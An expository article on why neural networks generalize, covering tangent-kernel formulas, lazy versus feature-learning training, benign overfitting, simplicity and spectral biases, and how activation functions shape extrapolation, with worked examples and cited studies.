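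Letting the coefficients depend on x matters because any function can then be written as a weighted sum of kernel values, even with a single training example. If the kernel is never zero, the coefficient a₁(x) = f(x)/K(x, x₁) is enough. The form of the equation therefore doesn't restrict what the function can be, and the result is informative only because of the particular integral that produces the coefficients. Courtois and colleagues find the dependence on x hard to interpret and prefer to stop one step earlier in the proof. At each instant of training, the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine, because the errors at that instant don't depend on x. The trained network is the starting network plus a long series of these small kernel machines, each with a slightly different kernel.

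The changing kernel also undermines the conclusion about representations. Only the formula for the gradients is predefined, and their values depend on the weights. In the example above, training turned a kernel that treated p and q equally into one that nearly ignores q, which is a simple case of feature learning.

Guo, He and Morel observed the same process in larger networks (*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*). They trained a network to separate points on a circle from points in a disk inside it. For several chosen points, the 100 nearest training points by ordinary distance were a mixture of both classes, but the 100 most similar by the tangent kernel became mostly of the same class during training. For images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, similarities were mixed before training, and afterwards they were high within each class and close to zero between classes.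 *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) reports a similar change in a network trained on materials, whose trained kernel brought related materials closer together even when their chemical compositions were far apart.

### When the kernel stays fixed

Domingos's description is almost literally right for networks with infinitely wide layers, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler studied in 2018. With so many units, each weight has to move only a tiny amount to fit the data, so the gradients hardly change and the tangent kernel keeps its starting value. This fixed kernel is called the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, 2019) proved that a wide enough network, once fully trained, makes the same predictions as kernel regression with the NTK. The architecture determines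 the kernel's features before training begins, and the data have no influence on them, as *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) stresses.

Small networks can behave like this too. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), scaling up a network's output pushes it towards "lazy" training, in which the kernel hardly changes, and scaling the output down pushes it towards "rich" training, in which the network learns features. The two-weight network shows why. Let it start with both weights at 1 and compute

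y = 1000(w₁² − 1)p + 1000(w₂² − 1)q

The weights now only have to move to about 1.0004 and 1.0002 to fit the training example, so the kernel stays almost constant. After training, this lazy network computes 0.8p + 0.4q, whereas the earlier rich network, with its small starting weights, computes roughly p. Both give 2 for the training example. The rich network has nearly found the rule from one example if the true output depends only on p, but the lazy network is right if the true output is 0.8p + 0.4q. Feature learning is thus an inductive bias that helps when only a few features of the input matter.

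### How far do fixed kernels fall behind?

If feature learning contributed little, networks with a fixed kernel would do as well as ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, Arora's convolutional version of the NTK scored 6% below the matching finite network and 10% above earlier pure kernel methods. The comparison with the finite network left out batch normalization and similar extras. So the architecture and a weighted sum of examples could achieve much of the network's performance on that task without learned features.

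The gap between a network and its NTK depends on the task and the amount of data. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) defines this "feature learning gap" as the NTK's test error minus that of the network it came from, with both trained on the same examples. On CIFAR-10, the two performed comparably up to about 10,000 examples. On artificial tasks, including functions that depend on only a few weighted sums of the inputs, the kernel fell significantly behind after about 1,000. For a large class of such functions, the number of examples a kernel needs grows polynomially or even exponentially with the problem size, while the number a network needs grows linearly or as a lower-degree polynomial.

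Sahraee-Ardakan, Emami and colleagues (2022), in *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions*, proved a more extreme result for inputs that spread out in every direction, with the number of examples growing only in proportion to the number of input coordinates. In that setting, a large class of fixed kernels, including the NTKs of fully connected networks with or without residual connections, can learn only linear functions. This is because two random inputs with many coordinates are almost at right angles, so all similarities between different inputs are close to zero, and over such a small range any smooth kernel is nearly a straight line. Networks with a fixed number of hidden units can do much better than linear models on such data, so here making a network wider can make it worse. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues present the result mainly as a warning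 about unrealistic assumptions on the data, since real images don't spread out in every direction.

The evidence from real data is more limited than it looks, because kernel methods need so much memory and computing time. For 50,000 training images, the table of similarities has 2.5 billion entries, and doubling the number of images multiplies the time for exact kernel regression by eight. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023) notes that these requirements had limited the study of infinitely wide networks to small datasets.

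A fixed kernel may still describe some current training well. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) examines fine-tuning language models on problems whose answers a program can check. It proposes that this fine-tuning is lazy, so a model learns well only the tasks that fit its kernel at the start. This hypothesis is plausible because fine-tuning begins from a network that has already learned many features. Even if it is correct, the kernel comes from the earlier training.

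### Exact formulas for real training

Domingos's proof assumes infinitely small training steps. Courtois and colleagues derived a version for steps of ordinary size, with an error bounded by a multiple of the sum of the squared step sizes. For linear regression, the error is zero.

Bell and colleagues eliminated the error. A real training step calculates the gradients on the training examples once, at the start, and the weights then jump to their new values. Their method keeps those training gradients fixed but averages the gradient for the new input over the straight line between the old and new weights. Adding up the steps gives the network exactly, as a sum of kernel machines, one per step. The sum reduces to a single kernel machine if the slope of the loss with respect to the output stays constant during training. Bell and colleagues show that this holds for classifiers trained with the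 usual cross-entropy loss, if the output is the logarithm of each class's probability. The network must also start with the same output for every input, which they arrange by setting the last layer's weights to zero.

This answers the objection about coefficients, but the coefficients no longer show which examples were difficult for the network. All of that information is now in the kernel. The kernel also has to treat a training image differently from an identical new image, because it takes their gradients at different points.

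In a test with three classes of points in 100 dimensions, the kernel formula matched a small ReLU network to within machine precision. On MNIST, evaluating the gradient for a new image only once per training step, as in the earlier formulas, gave a poor match, while 200 evaluations per step gave an accurate one. In most directions, the small network's kernel values grew with distance from the training data, and its predictions became more confident, whether or not that confidence was justified.

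Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, use a formula for a network's loss on a new example, rather than its output. This loss equals the starting loss minus the average of a path kernel over the training examples, all weighted equally. The kernel is symmetric, but calculating it requires the correct answer for the new example, so the formula is useful for analysing networks, not for making predictions. They also note that a kernel that adapts to the data during training can outperform a fixed one.

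Engineers rarely use plain gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples at each step, and Adam also keeps a running average of past gradients, called momentum, and rescales each weight's steps. Guo, He and Morel proved in *On Interpolation Formulas* that the network's average output over the random choices still approximately follows Domingos's formula. Momentum makes earlier gradients count for exponentially less, and rescaling changes the kernel by giving less weight to directions in which gradients have fluctuated a lot. The error bound is proportional to the learning rate for SGD but to its square root for Adam, so a learning rate 100 times smaller reduces the bound for Adam only tenfold. Their later paper, *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026), added the next terms, which depend on the curvature of the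 loss and the noise from random batches. The theorems require smooth activation functions, so they don't strictly cover ReLU networks, although several of the experiments use ReLU.

### Directions the training data never reach

The formula does identify one way extrapolation fails. Training changes the output for a new input only through the tangent kernel between that input and the training examples. For example, if the model is y = w₁p + w₂q and q is 0 in every training example, the kernel between the new input p = 0, q = 1 and each training example is zero. The output for that input is w₂, which stays at its initial value however long training lasts.

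Guo, He and Morel turn this into a theorem about the error that remains after training. With squared error, the loss keeps falling as long as the kernel can act on any part of the remaining error. Once training has settled, the remaining error must therefore lie close to the kernel's null space, the set of functions that the kernel maps to zero. This result nearly restates that training has stopped, and it doesn't bound the size of the remaining error. The theorem also averages over inputs from the training distribution, so it supports claims about other inputs only by analogy with cases like the one above.

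The paper's clearest experiment uses a network with six ReLU units and the target y = 2x + 1. The training inputs run from 0 to 1.98. Each unit has a threshold below which it returns 0. When all six thresholds started at 1, every unit was active on some of the training inputs, and the test error fell steadily. When one threshold started at 2, that unit returned 0 throughout training, so gradient descent never changed it. It then switched on for test inputs above 2 and added an untrained slope to the output, so the test error stayed higher. The gradients at those test inputs have a component in a direction that is missing from the gradients at the training inputs.

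The results for images are less clear. A network trained on handwritten digits recognized printed versions of 0 to 5 and 8 fairly well but did poorly on 6, 7 and 9. Printed letters had low kernel similarity to all the handwritten digits. Guo, He and Morel count this as evidence of an extrapolation gap, but low similarity may be appropriate, since no digit is the right answer for the letter M.

A model can still fail when no directions are missing. Suppose the true rule is y = 2x and the model is y = w|x|. Positive training examples are enough to teach the model its only weight, w = 2, but at x = −100 it predicts 200 when the correct value is −200.

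Courtois and colleagues tested whether a network could extrapolate when filling in a shape from its outline, a task that a simple algorithm can solve perfectly. They trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that processes an image at several scales, on 10,000 shapes. Its answers overlapped the correct ones by 99.8%, and it filled in some tricky new shapes perfectly. On a much more elaborate shape, the overlap dropped to 51%, so the network had not learned the general algorithm.

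In the one-dimensional version of the task, the network has to output, at each position, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Courtois and colleagues used the architecture they had designed for counting odd and even. Trained only on strings with ten 1s, it had an error of about 10⁻⁷ on strings with twenty. When they added convolutional layers, training produced an imperfect solution whose error rose from 10⁻⁴ on strings with four 1s to 10⁻² on strings with twenty. When they instead widened the window of one convolution, training no longer converged.

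Courtois and colleagues conclude that networks learn by similarity and that nothing guarantees they will extrapolate. They are right that extrapolation isn't guaranteed. But the formula, setting aside its smoothness condition, applies equally to the version that extrapolated and to the versions that didn't, so similarity to the training examples can't by itself explain the difference. The task was the same in each case, but the architecture differed.

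## Why does a network that can fit any labels settle on a useful fit?

An exact fit to the training data doesn't show that a network has learned anything useful. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) gave each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 a label drawn at random from the ten classes. Standard image networks still reached zero training error, with the same training settings used for the true labels. Their error on test images was 90%, the same as guessing. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that no method could have done better, because the random labels have no statistical relationship to the test labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the training error stayed at zero and the test error rose towards 90% as the share of random labels grew.

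The same networks classify new photographs well when the training labels are correct. The traditional explanation for such success was that a model with too little capacity to fit noise can only fit real patterns. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment rules this out. Test error on random labels has to be high, so a model of limited capacity would also have had a high training error, but these networks had none. With correct labels, switching off the regularizers, the standard safeguards against overfitting, reduced test accuracy only slightly.

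Even a small ReLU network can fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that 2n + d weights are enough to produce any outputs on n inputs of d numbers each. Their construction uses d weights to compute a weighted sum that gives each input a different value. It then uses n units, each with its own threshold and output weight, to build a piecewise linear function that maps those values to the required outputs. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, this takes 103,072 weights. A network of ordinary size could therefore fit all the correct training labels and still label the test images in almost any way.

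### When fitting noise does little harm

Real labels contain mistakes, and a network that fits the training data exactly fits the mistakes too. Shalizi calculates that this doubles the expected error for new outputs at the training inputs. At other inputs, the damage depends on how far the effect of a wrong label spreads.

Suppose the correct output is always 0, but the only training example has an output of 1 by mistake. A model with no weights returns 0 everywhere and is right. A model with one weight, y = w₁p, can fit the example exactly. If p is 0.1 in that example, the fit needs w₁ = 10, so the model returns 10 at p = 1. A larger model, y = w₁p + w₂q, has a second input q, which is 1 in the training example. Gradient descent from zero ends at w₁ ≈ 0.10 and w₂ ≈ 0.99, and the model returns about 1.09 at p = 1, q = 1. As the model grows, the error rises from 0 to 10 and then falls. This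 pattern is called double descent. The error peaks when the model has just enough weights to fit the data exactly, because only one setting of the weights then gives an exact fit.

With many more weights, a wrong label can have very little effect on other inputs, which researchers call benign overfitting. Whether this happens depends on the inductive bias. In *Strong Inductive Biases Provably Prevent Harmless Interpolation*, Aerni, Milanta and colleagues (2023) studied kernels that compare two inputs patch by patch. A small patch, or filter, gives the kernel a strong bias towards functions that depend only on neighbouring values within an input. The true function in their theorem is a product of neighbouring values, so the strong bias suits the task. Even so, below a certain filter size, the exact fit to noisy data did worse than a regularized fit that ignored the noise. Above that size,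 adding data reduced the errors of both fits at the same rate, and the best regularized fit included part of the noise.

They found the same pattern in small convolutional networks trained to tell circles from crosses. The shapes were at most 5 × 5 pixels, and 20% of the 200 training images had the wrong label. With small filters, the networks did best if training stopped before they had fit any of the wrong labels. With large filters, they did best if it stopped after they had fit them all. When every label was correct, an exact fit did no harm at any filter size. This is probably because a network with small filters has few ways to treat one image as an exception. To label one cross a circle, it has to change filters that it also uses on all the other images.

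Some exceptions are facts that a network should store. Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", but a language model also needs to produce "went" for "go". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, Physical Review X, November 2026) analyses when one model can both learn a rule and memorise facts. The inputs are long lists of random numbers. Most training labels follow a rule, the sign of a fixed weighted sum of the inputs, and the rest are random and stand for facts. A good learner applies the rule to new inputs and returns the right label for each fact.

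A linear model can't do both well, because weights that express the rule give random answers on the facts. Kernel methods can, thanks to the geometry of high dimensions. Let ρ be the dot product of two inputs divided by the number of coordinates. It is about 1 for an input with itself and typically around 0.01 for two random inputs with 10,000 coordinates. In this setting, the kernels behave like

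K = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

For two different inputs, ρ² is only about 0.0001, so the second term has almost no effect on predictions for new inputs. On a training input, both terms contribute fully. The first term can therefore represent the rule while the second stores individual labels.

The activation function sets the balance between the two terms. With squared error and 10% facts, a ratio μ₁/μ⋆ of about 1.03 combines perfect recall with the lowest error on the rule. For very wide networks with random hidden weights, the formulas give a ratio of about 1.7 with ReLU and 3.3 with erf, an S-shaped curve similar to tanh. Farné and colleagues found that the ReLU kernel could fit the random labels almost perfectly and still predict the rule well, while the erf kernel could not. Halving the kernels' error on the rule takes about four times as much data, compared with twice as much for the best possible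 learner. Saravanan's *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature Decoder-Only Transformers* analyses when a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can store a few facts exactly and still apply the rule as well as possible.

Farné and colleagues also tested trained networks on a version of the task built from CIFAR-10. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were the random labels given to 1,228 photographs of automobiles, out of 6,144 training images. After training, they froze the hidden layers and refitted only the output layer, with different amounts of regularization. With random hidden layers, the output layer that was best at telling cats from dogs mislabeled a substantial fraction of the automobiles. With the hidden layers of a trained four-layer network, the best output layer still matched the random labels of all the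 automobiles. The result for a trained two-layer network was in between.

Farné and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove depth alone is responsible. The task is also easier than the theoretical one because all the facts concern automobiles and the rule never does, so a network can separate the two by recognizing automobiles. *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* studied modular arithmetic, where no such cue separates the noisy examples from the clean ones. Large two-layer networks formed a general solution internally, but fitting the noisy labels suppressed it in the output.

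### What a network computes before training

Benign overfitting explains why noise need not ruin a good fit, but not why the network finds a good fit. One possible reason is that most settings of the weights compute simple functions, so a network that fits the data usually fits it with a simple function. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) looked for such a preference in networks with random weights. Training data and gradient descent have not shaped these networks, so any pattern must come from the architecture and the way the weights are drawn.

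For each architecture, they drew the weights and biases at random from fixed ranges, close to those that engineers use to start training. They then ran the network on a 64 × 64 grid of points, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and turned the outputs into a picture in shades of grey. Finally, they measured the complexity of the picture in three ways:

- **Frequency.** They split the function into waves and averaged the frequencies, weighted by the size of each wave. A function made of a wave of size 3 at frequency 1 and a wave of size 1 at frequency 5 scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 5)/4 = 2.
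- **Polynomial order.** They did the same with polynomials in place of waves, averaging the order instead of the frequency.
- **Compressibility.** They rounded the outputs to ten levels and ran a compression algorithm that builds a dictionary of patterns. Complex functions need larger dictionaries.

The three measures agreed closely. If random weights produced random functions, the pictures would look like static. With ReLU, virtually all of them were smooth and simple. Other components had different effects:

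| Component | Complexity of the function with random weights |
|---|---|
| ReLU | low at any depth and weight size |
| Smooth relatives of ReLU, such as GELU | low, but rises slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, sine, Gaussian | rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Layer normalization | removes the effect of weight size |
| Residual connections | among the lowest levels at any depth, for every activation function tested |
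| Multiplying units' outputs together | higher, even with ReLU, and rises with depth and weight size |
| Width | no effect |

Simple arithmetic explains much of the table. If a unit's weights and bias all become ten times larger, its total z becomes 10z. ReLU then returns max(0, 10z) = 10·max(0, z), which has the same shape. A sine unit returns sin(10z), which oscillates ten times as fast, and tanh(10z) changes from a gentle slope to nearly a step. Stacking layers compounds these effects. Layer normalization shifts and rescales a layer's totals to mean 0 and variance 1, so a tenfold increase in the weights cancels out. A residual connection carries the input past the non-linear function, so fewer of these functions compound. Multiplication creates new frequencies. For example, cos 3x · cos 5x equals ½ cos 2x + ½ cos 8x, which contains a faster wave than either factor.

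ReLU networks can still represent complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights. Teney and colleagues trained networks to reproduce a photograph and then shuffled the weights within each layer. The ReLU networks went back to computing simple functions. Networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian units kept some of their complexity, because part of it came from the size of the weights, which shuffling doesn't change.

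### Fitting the data by guesswork

A preference in untrained networks matters only if it affects which fit they end up with. The preference can be counted for a single unit that returns 1 if w₁u + w₂v + b is above 0 and 0 otherwise, where u and v are bits and w₁, w₂ and b are each −1, 0 or 1. Of the 27 settings, 12 always return 0 and 4 always return 1. This means 16 of the 27 settings compute a constant, although only 2 of the 16 functions of two bits are constant. No other function comes up more than once, and some, such as exclusive or, never come up.

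Now suppose that the correct output is 0 for both training inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 0). Four functions of two bits fit these examples, and 15 of the 27 settings produce one of them. 12 of those 15 always return 0. Drawing settings at random until one fits the data would therefore give "always 0" with probability 80%, compared with 25% if the four functions were equally likely.

Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chris Mingard and their co-authors, whose work Teney and colleagues describe, found a similar bias towards simple functions in randomly drawn ReLU networks with binary inputs or outputs. They proposed using the chance of drawing each function at random as a prior probability and updating it on the training data with Bayes' rule. They also gave preliminary evidence that stochastic gradient descent reaches each function about as often as this prior predicts.

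Ping-yeh Chiang and co-authors trained networks by drawing weights at random until they fit the training data. According to Teney and colleagues, the resulting networks also did well on test data. Gradient descent can't explain this result, because it wasn't used. But the chance that random weights fit the data falls quickly with each added example, so the method is practical only for small training sets.

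Chiang and co-authors attributed the result to the loss landscape, the way the loss varies with the weights. Teney and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different loss, and guesswork still succeeded. Guesswork failed when they switched to an architecture with no preference among frequencies, a sum of sine waves in which the weights set each wave's size and position. With random weights, this network's output looks like static. When trained by gradient descent on 40% of a photograph's pixels, it reproduced those pixels perfectly but returned essentially random values for the others. This is strong evidence that an exact fit is useful only if the architecture favours suitable functions.

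### Does the preference survive training?

To test whether the starting preference affects ordinary training, Teney and colleagues used a task that needs a complex function. The input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15. The correct output is 1 if the remainder when their sum is divided by M is at most M/2, and 0 otherwise. As the sum increases, the output changes twice every ten steps for M = 10 and twice every four steps for M = 4.

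Four-layer ReLU networks solved the task only for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, they reached perfect training accuracy but failed on new cases. Teney and colleagues then tried tanh, sine and Gaussian units, and multiplied each unit's total input by a constant before applying the activation function. With the right constant, some of these networks solved all three versions. For Gaussian units, the best constant was larger for smaller M, when the correct output changes more often. All these networks could fit the training data, so the difference on new cases came from the architecture. But choosing the constant takes extra examples or prior knowledge of the task. Some activation functions also failed with every constant, so matching the network's complexity to the task's isn't enough.

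A second task gave the networks a choice between an easy cue and a harder one. Each image showed a handwritten digit beside a strip of a single shade, and both the digit and the shade indicated the correct output. Networks with a strong preference for simple functions relied on the shade, the easier cue. As the constant grew, the networks first got better at using the digit and then got worse again. Relying on an easy cue is called shortcut learning, and it can make a network with a good test score fail when the cue is missing.

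The same components matter in language models. Teney and colleagues gave an untrained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, one random token (a word or piece of a word) and let it generate 100 more. They did this 1,000 times, with new random weights each time. The sequences were fairly repetitive and compressed well. Replacing the model's GELU units with ReLU made them simpler still, and tanh or sine made them more complex. The test shows that the preference for simplicity exists in a transformer before training, but it doesn't measure how much remains after training on large amounts of text.

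### What gradient descent adds

Gradient descent itself makes some fits more likely than others. Networks trained with it tend to learn slow variations in the data before fast ones, a tendency researchers call spectral bias. Two groups independently demonstrated it for ReLU networks in 2019.

A model with two weights shows how it works:

y = a·sin x + 0.1c·sin 10x

A change in c moves the output only a tenth as much as an equal change in a, and gradient descent also changes c ten times more slowly for the same error. The model therefore learns the fast wave 100 times more slowly than the slow one. It can still favor the slow wave after it fits the data exactly. Suppose the training inputs are 0°, 40°, 80° and so on up to 320°. Sin 10x equals sin x at all of these inputs, so the data don't determine how to divide the fit between the two waves. If the correct outputs are sin x and both weights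 start at zero, training ends with about 99% of the fit in the slow wave and 1% in the fast one.

Random weights favour the slow wave too. If a and c come from the same range, the fast wave is on average a tenth of the size of the slow one. Gradient descent strengthens this preference from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100. Without the 0.1 in the formula, random weights would favour neither wave, and gradient descent would split the fit equally between them. So in this model, the architecture determines which wave is favoured, and gradient descent affects how strongly.

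Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues (2022), in *How You Start Matters for Generalization*, proved a form of spectral bias that holds for nearly any model trained by gradient flow. The changes that training makes shrink to zero at high enough frequencies. The theorem doesn't specify how high, so it can't guarantee a smooth fit. In one experiment, they trained networks on eight points from a sum of two slow sine waves. ReLU networks fit a smooth curve through the points at every depth, while the curves fit by sine and Gaussian networks became more erratic as layers were added.

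Ramasinghe and colleagues concluded that the starting weights are decisive, because fast waves in the untrained network remain after training. They report that even ReLU networks generalize badly if they start with enough fast waves. Teney and colleagues disagree. They trained ReLU networks on fast waves and then on slower ones, and the fast waves remained at first but eventually disappeared. They think the architecture shapes both the untrained network and the trained one, and that the earlier experiments were too short.

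A more recent study suggests that running time isn't the whole explanation. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and varied the size of the starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5 times a standard scale, keeping everything else the same. With plain stochastic gradient descent, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, every network fitted at least 99.5% of the training data, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Extending training to 5,000 passes through the data barely changed this gap. With Adam, the gap was only 4.3 percentage points. A standard recipe for stochastic gradient descent, with a higher learning rate and a penalty on large weights, eliminated the gap and reached 94.2% accuracy.

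Different training methods may partly explain the disagreement. In the eight-point experiment, Ramasinghe and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with a very low learning rate, which tends to preserve the influence of the starting weights. Teney and colleagues trained their image networks with Adam, which mostly removes that influence.

The large gap is also evidence that training itself matters. The networks used batch normalization, which rescales each unit's totals across a batch of images and so largely cancels the effect of the weights' size. Before training, small and large weights should therefore have given much the same functions, up to scale. The difference in accuracy must have arisen mainly during training, as it did for the lazy and rich versions of the two-weight network. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that stochastic gradient descent merely samples from the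 functions that the untrained network is already likely to compute.

But Das and colleagues measured whether the size of the starting weights still mattered. Every network in their main comparison had the same architecture, so they don't show that training erases the architecture's preference. A training recipe that removes all trace of the starting weights may still lead to simple functions because the network uses ReLUs.

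The evidence from *Neural Redshift* has limits too. Most of the networks were small, and measuring frequencies required functions of only two inputs. The grid also ran only from −1 to 1, the usual range of normalized data. The results therefore cover how a network fills gaps near its data, but not what it does far outside that range.

### When simplicity is the wrong preference

A preference for simple functions helps only when the true function is simple in the same sense. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that the length of a description depends on the language, so any preference can count as a preference for simplicity in some language. The rule in the modulo task, for example, takes one sentence to state, but its output changes constantly as the sum increases. ReLU networks are biased towards functions that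 vary slowly, which isn't the same as being biased towards rules that are easy to state.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for ordinary tasks on which ReLU's simplicity bias does harm. They learned the activation function from data, building it from about 50 connected straight pieces between −5 and 5, with no built-in bias toward smoothness. An inner loop trained a network with the current activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve results on held-out examples. Each round used new starting weights and a new split of the data, so the function had to work for more than one network.

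On four standard image collections, the learned activation functions brought almost no improvement. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, which engineers already use widely. When it started from zero, it ended at wave-like functions that worked about as well. So ReLU is one of several functions that suit image classification.

The results were different when the networks had to output the class as a number, for example 7 for a picture of a 7, instead of choosing among ten options. The learned functions were clearly better than ReLU. They were also more jagged, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

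Tables of data, such as customer records, gave similar results. In a table, a small change in the input can cause a sudden change in the output. For instance, sales may change sharply between Saturday and Monday, which are only two days apart. Over 16 such datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which handle sudden changes easily. Learned activation functions closed the gap. Learning a separate function for each column as well sometimes put the networks ahead of the trees. On some datasets, though, simple functions were best and ReLU did quite well.

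In several arithmetic tasks, learned activation functions also eliminated grokking, a long delay between fitting the training data and succeeding on new cases. Teney and colleagues take this as evidence that a mismatch between architecture and task causes the delay.

In these experiments, the architecture favored better fits because data had shaped it. Researchers in the field as a whole probably did something similar more slowly, by trying many designs on image tasks and keeping those that worked. If so, ReLU suits images partly because earlier image data influenced its selection.

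Changing the order of the training data can also counteract a bias towards simplicity, without changing the architecture. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), by Christopher Summerfield and co-authors, reports that people and networks both tend to learn rules that are too simple for the data. Teaching simple rules before the exceptions helped both overcome this bias, and learners who had already practised on simple tasks benefited more.

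## What does the activation function decide where there are no data?

Far outside the range of the training data, no example constrains a network's output, which depends largely on what the activation function does with very large numbers.

### Three continuations of one curve

Suppose the target is sin x and the training data cover angles from 0° to 90°. Three small models fit it well. With u standing for the angle divided by 30°, a network of three ReLU units can compute

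0.5·max(0, u) − 0.134·max(0, u − 1) − 0.232·max(0, u − 2)

A ReLU network can join the true values of sin x at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° with straight lines. A single tanh unit can compute 1.15·tanh(0.9x), with x in radians, and a single sine unit can compute sin x. Between 0° and 90°, all three are within 0.04 of sin x.

| Angle | ReLU | Tanh | Sine (the true value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
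| 90° | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 270° | 1.80 | 1.15 | −1.00 |
| 450° | 2.61 | 1.15 | 1.00 |

Past 60°, all three ReLU units are on and their slopes add up to 0.134 per 30°, so the output rises in a straight line without limit. The tanh model levels off at 1.15 because tanh approaches 1 for large inputs. The sine unit repeats every 360°.

Trained networks show the same pattern. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) trained networks with 512 hidden units on points between −5 and 5, leaving a gap from −1 to 1. The targets were x, tanh x, sin x and x². Outside the data, the outputs of ReLU networks diverged towards infinity and those of tanh networks levelled off. They also proved that a ReLU network of any fixed depth and width approaches a straight line in every direction and that a tanh network approaches a constant, so neither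 can follow a sine wave indefinitely. The proof uses only the activation function's behaviour for very large inputs, so it extends to most variants of ReLU.

The shape of one unit can still be a poor guide to the shape of the whole network. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is nearly flat for large negative inputs and nearly straight for large positive ones. Even so, when Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a GELU network with 64 hidden units on x² between −3 and 3, its output grew without bound on both sides. Of its units, 34 had positive input weights and grew to the right, while the other 30 had negative ones and grew to the left. At x = 200 the network returned about 1,100, but the correct answer is 40,000.

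These differences matter in practice. In *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering*, Kumar (2025) trained three networks to predict settlement, which is how far the ground sinks under a building. The true settlement after t years was 100·(1 − e^(−t/2)) mm, and the training data were 20 measurements from the first two years. The networks differed only in their activation functions, and all fitted the data to within 2 or 3 mm on average. For year ten, the ReLU network predicted about 290 mm, and the tanh and sigmoid networks about 60 mm. The correct value was 99.3 mm. The tanh and sigmoid curves had roughly the right shape, since real settlement also levels off, but they levelled off too early, near the last measured values.

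An activation function that levels off can also give good predictions. The 2026 paper *Heavy Quarkonium Spectrum and Decay Constants from a Neural-Network-Based Holographic Model* fits the masses of particles made of a heavy quark and its antiquark. Tanh matched the measured masses to within 0.5%. For the higher excited states, ReLU overestimated them by more than 5% and SiLU, another smooth relative of ReLU, by more than 8%. The paper mistakenly describes SiLU as bounded. SiLU returns almost z for a large positive z, so its overshoot, like ReLU's, is unsurprising.

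### Where the straight line begins

A ReLU network continues in a straight line after its last bend, which could in principle lie arbitrarily far beyond the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the line usually starts just outside the data.

Their Theorem 1 covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on squared error in the infinitely wide regime, where the neural tangent kernel stays fixed. Take any direction v and move a distance t along it from the origin. For any further step h > 0,

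f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → β·h as t → ∞

The slope β depends on the training data and the direction, so the network can approach different lines along different rays. The distance t needed to bring the network's slope within ε of β grows only in proportion to 1/ε, so going ten times farther out cuts the upper bound on the slope's error to a tenth.

A rough calculation gives the same rate. Along the ray, a unit's total input is t·(w·v) + b, so it switches on or off at t = −b/(w·v). Training barely changes the weights in this regime, so if w·v and b are initially drawn from the same bell curve, about 3% of the units switch beyond t = 10 and about 0.3% beyond t = 100. Each switch bends the output, so the output is close to a line far along the ray, where few switches remain.

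To check ordinary networks, Xu and colleagues trained networks with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer, using more than 2,000 combinations of task and training settings. For each trained network, they picked 5,000 random directions. Along each direction, they fitted a straight line to 100 of the network's predictions, starting at the edge of the training data. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation that the line explains. They write in the main text that R² was always above 0.99, but in the appendix they give the more careful figure of more than 96% of cases. The 0.99 threshold is demanding, since a straight line fitted to x² between 1 and 11 has an R² of only about 0.96.

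As the theorem suggests, the ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, even with 20,000 training examples. With suitable settings, they did extrapolate the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is straight along every ray from the origin, although it is not a linear function overall.

The outputs of some networks approach a constant instead. Kang and co-authors, whose work Rocha and colleagues discuss, studied networks with high-dimensional inputs on eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended towards the constant that would give the lowest average training loss. Rocha and colleagues therefore limit the claim that outputs grow without limit along straight lines to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization layers, which excludes most image classifiers.

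### Linear targets need data in every direction

A network that continues in straight lines should do well on a linear target, but only if the data set the right slope on every side. Take the network

a·max(0, x) + c·max(0, −x)

and the target 2x. If all the training inputs are positive, gradient descent brings a to 2 and never changes c. At x = −100 the network returns 100c, which is correct only if c happened to start at −2. A single negative example would have fixed this. The model y = wx needs only one example of either sign, because it cannot bend at zero.

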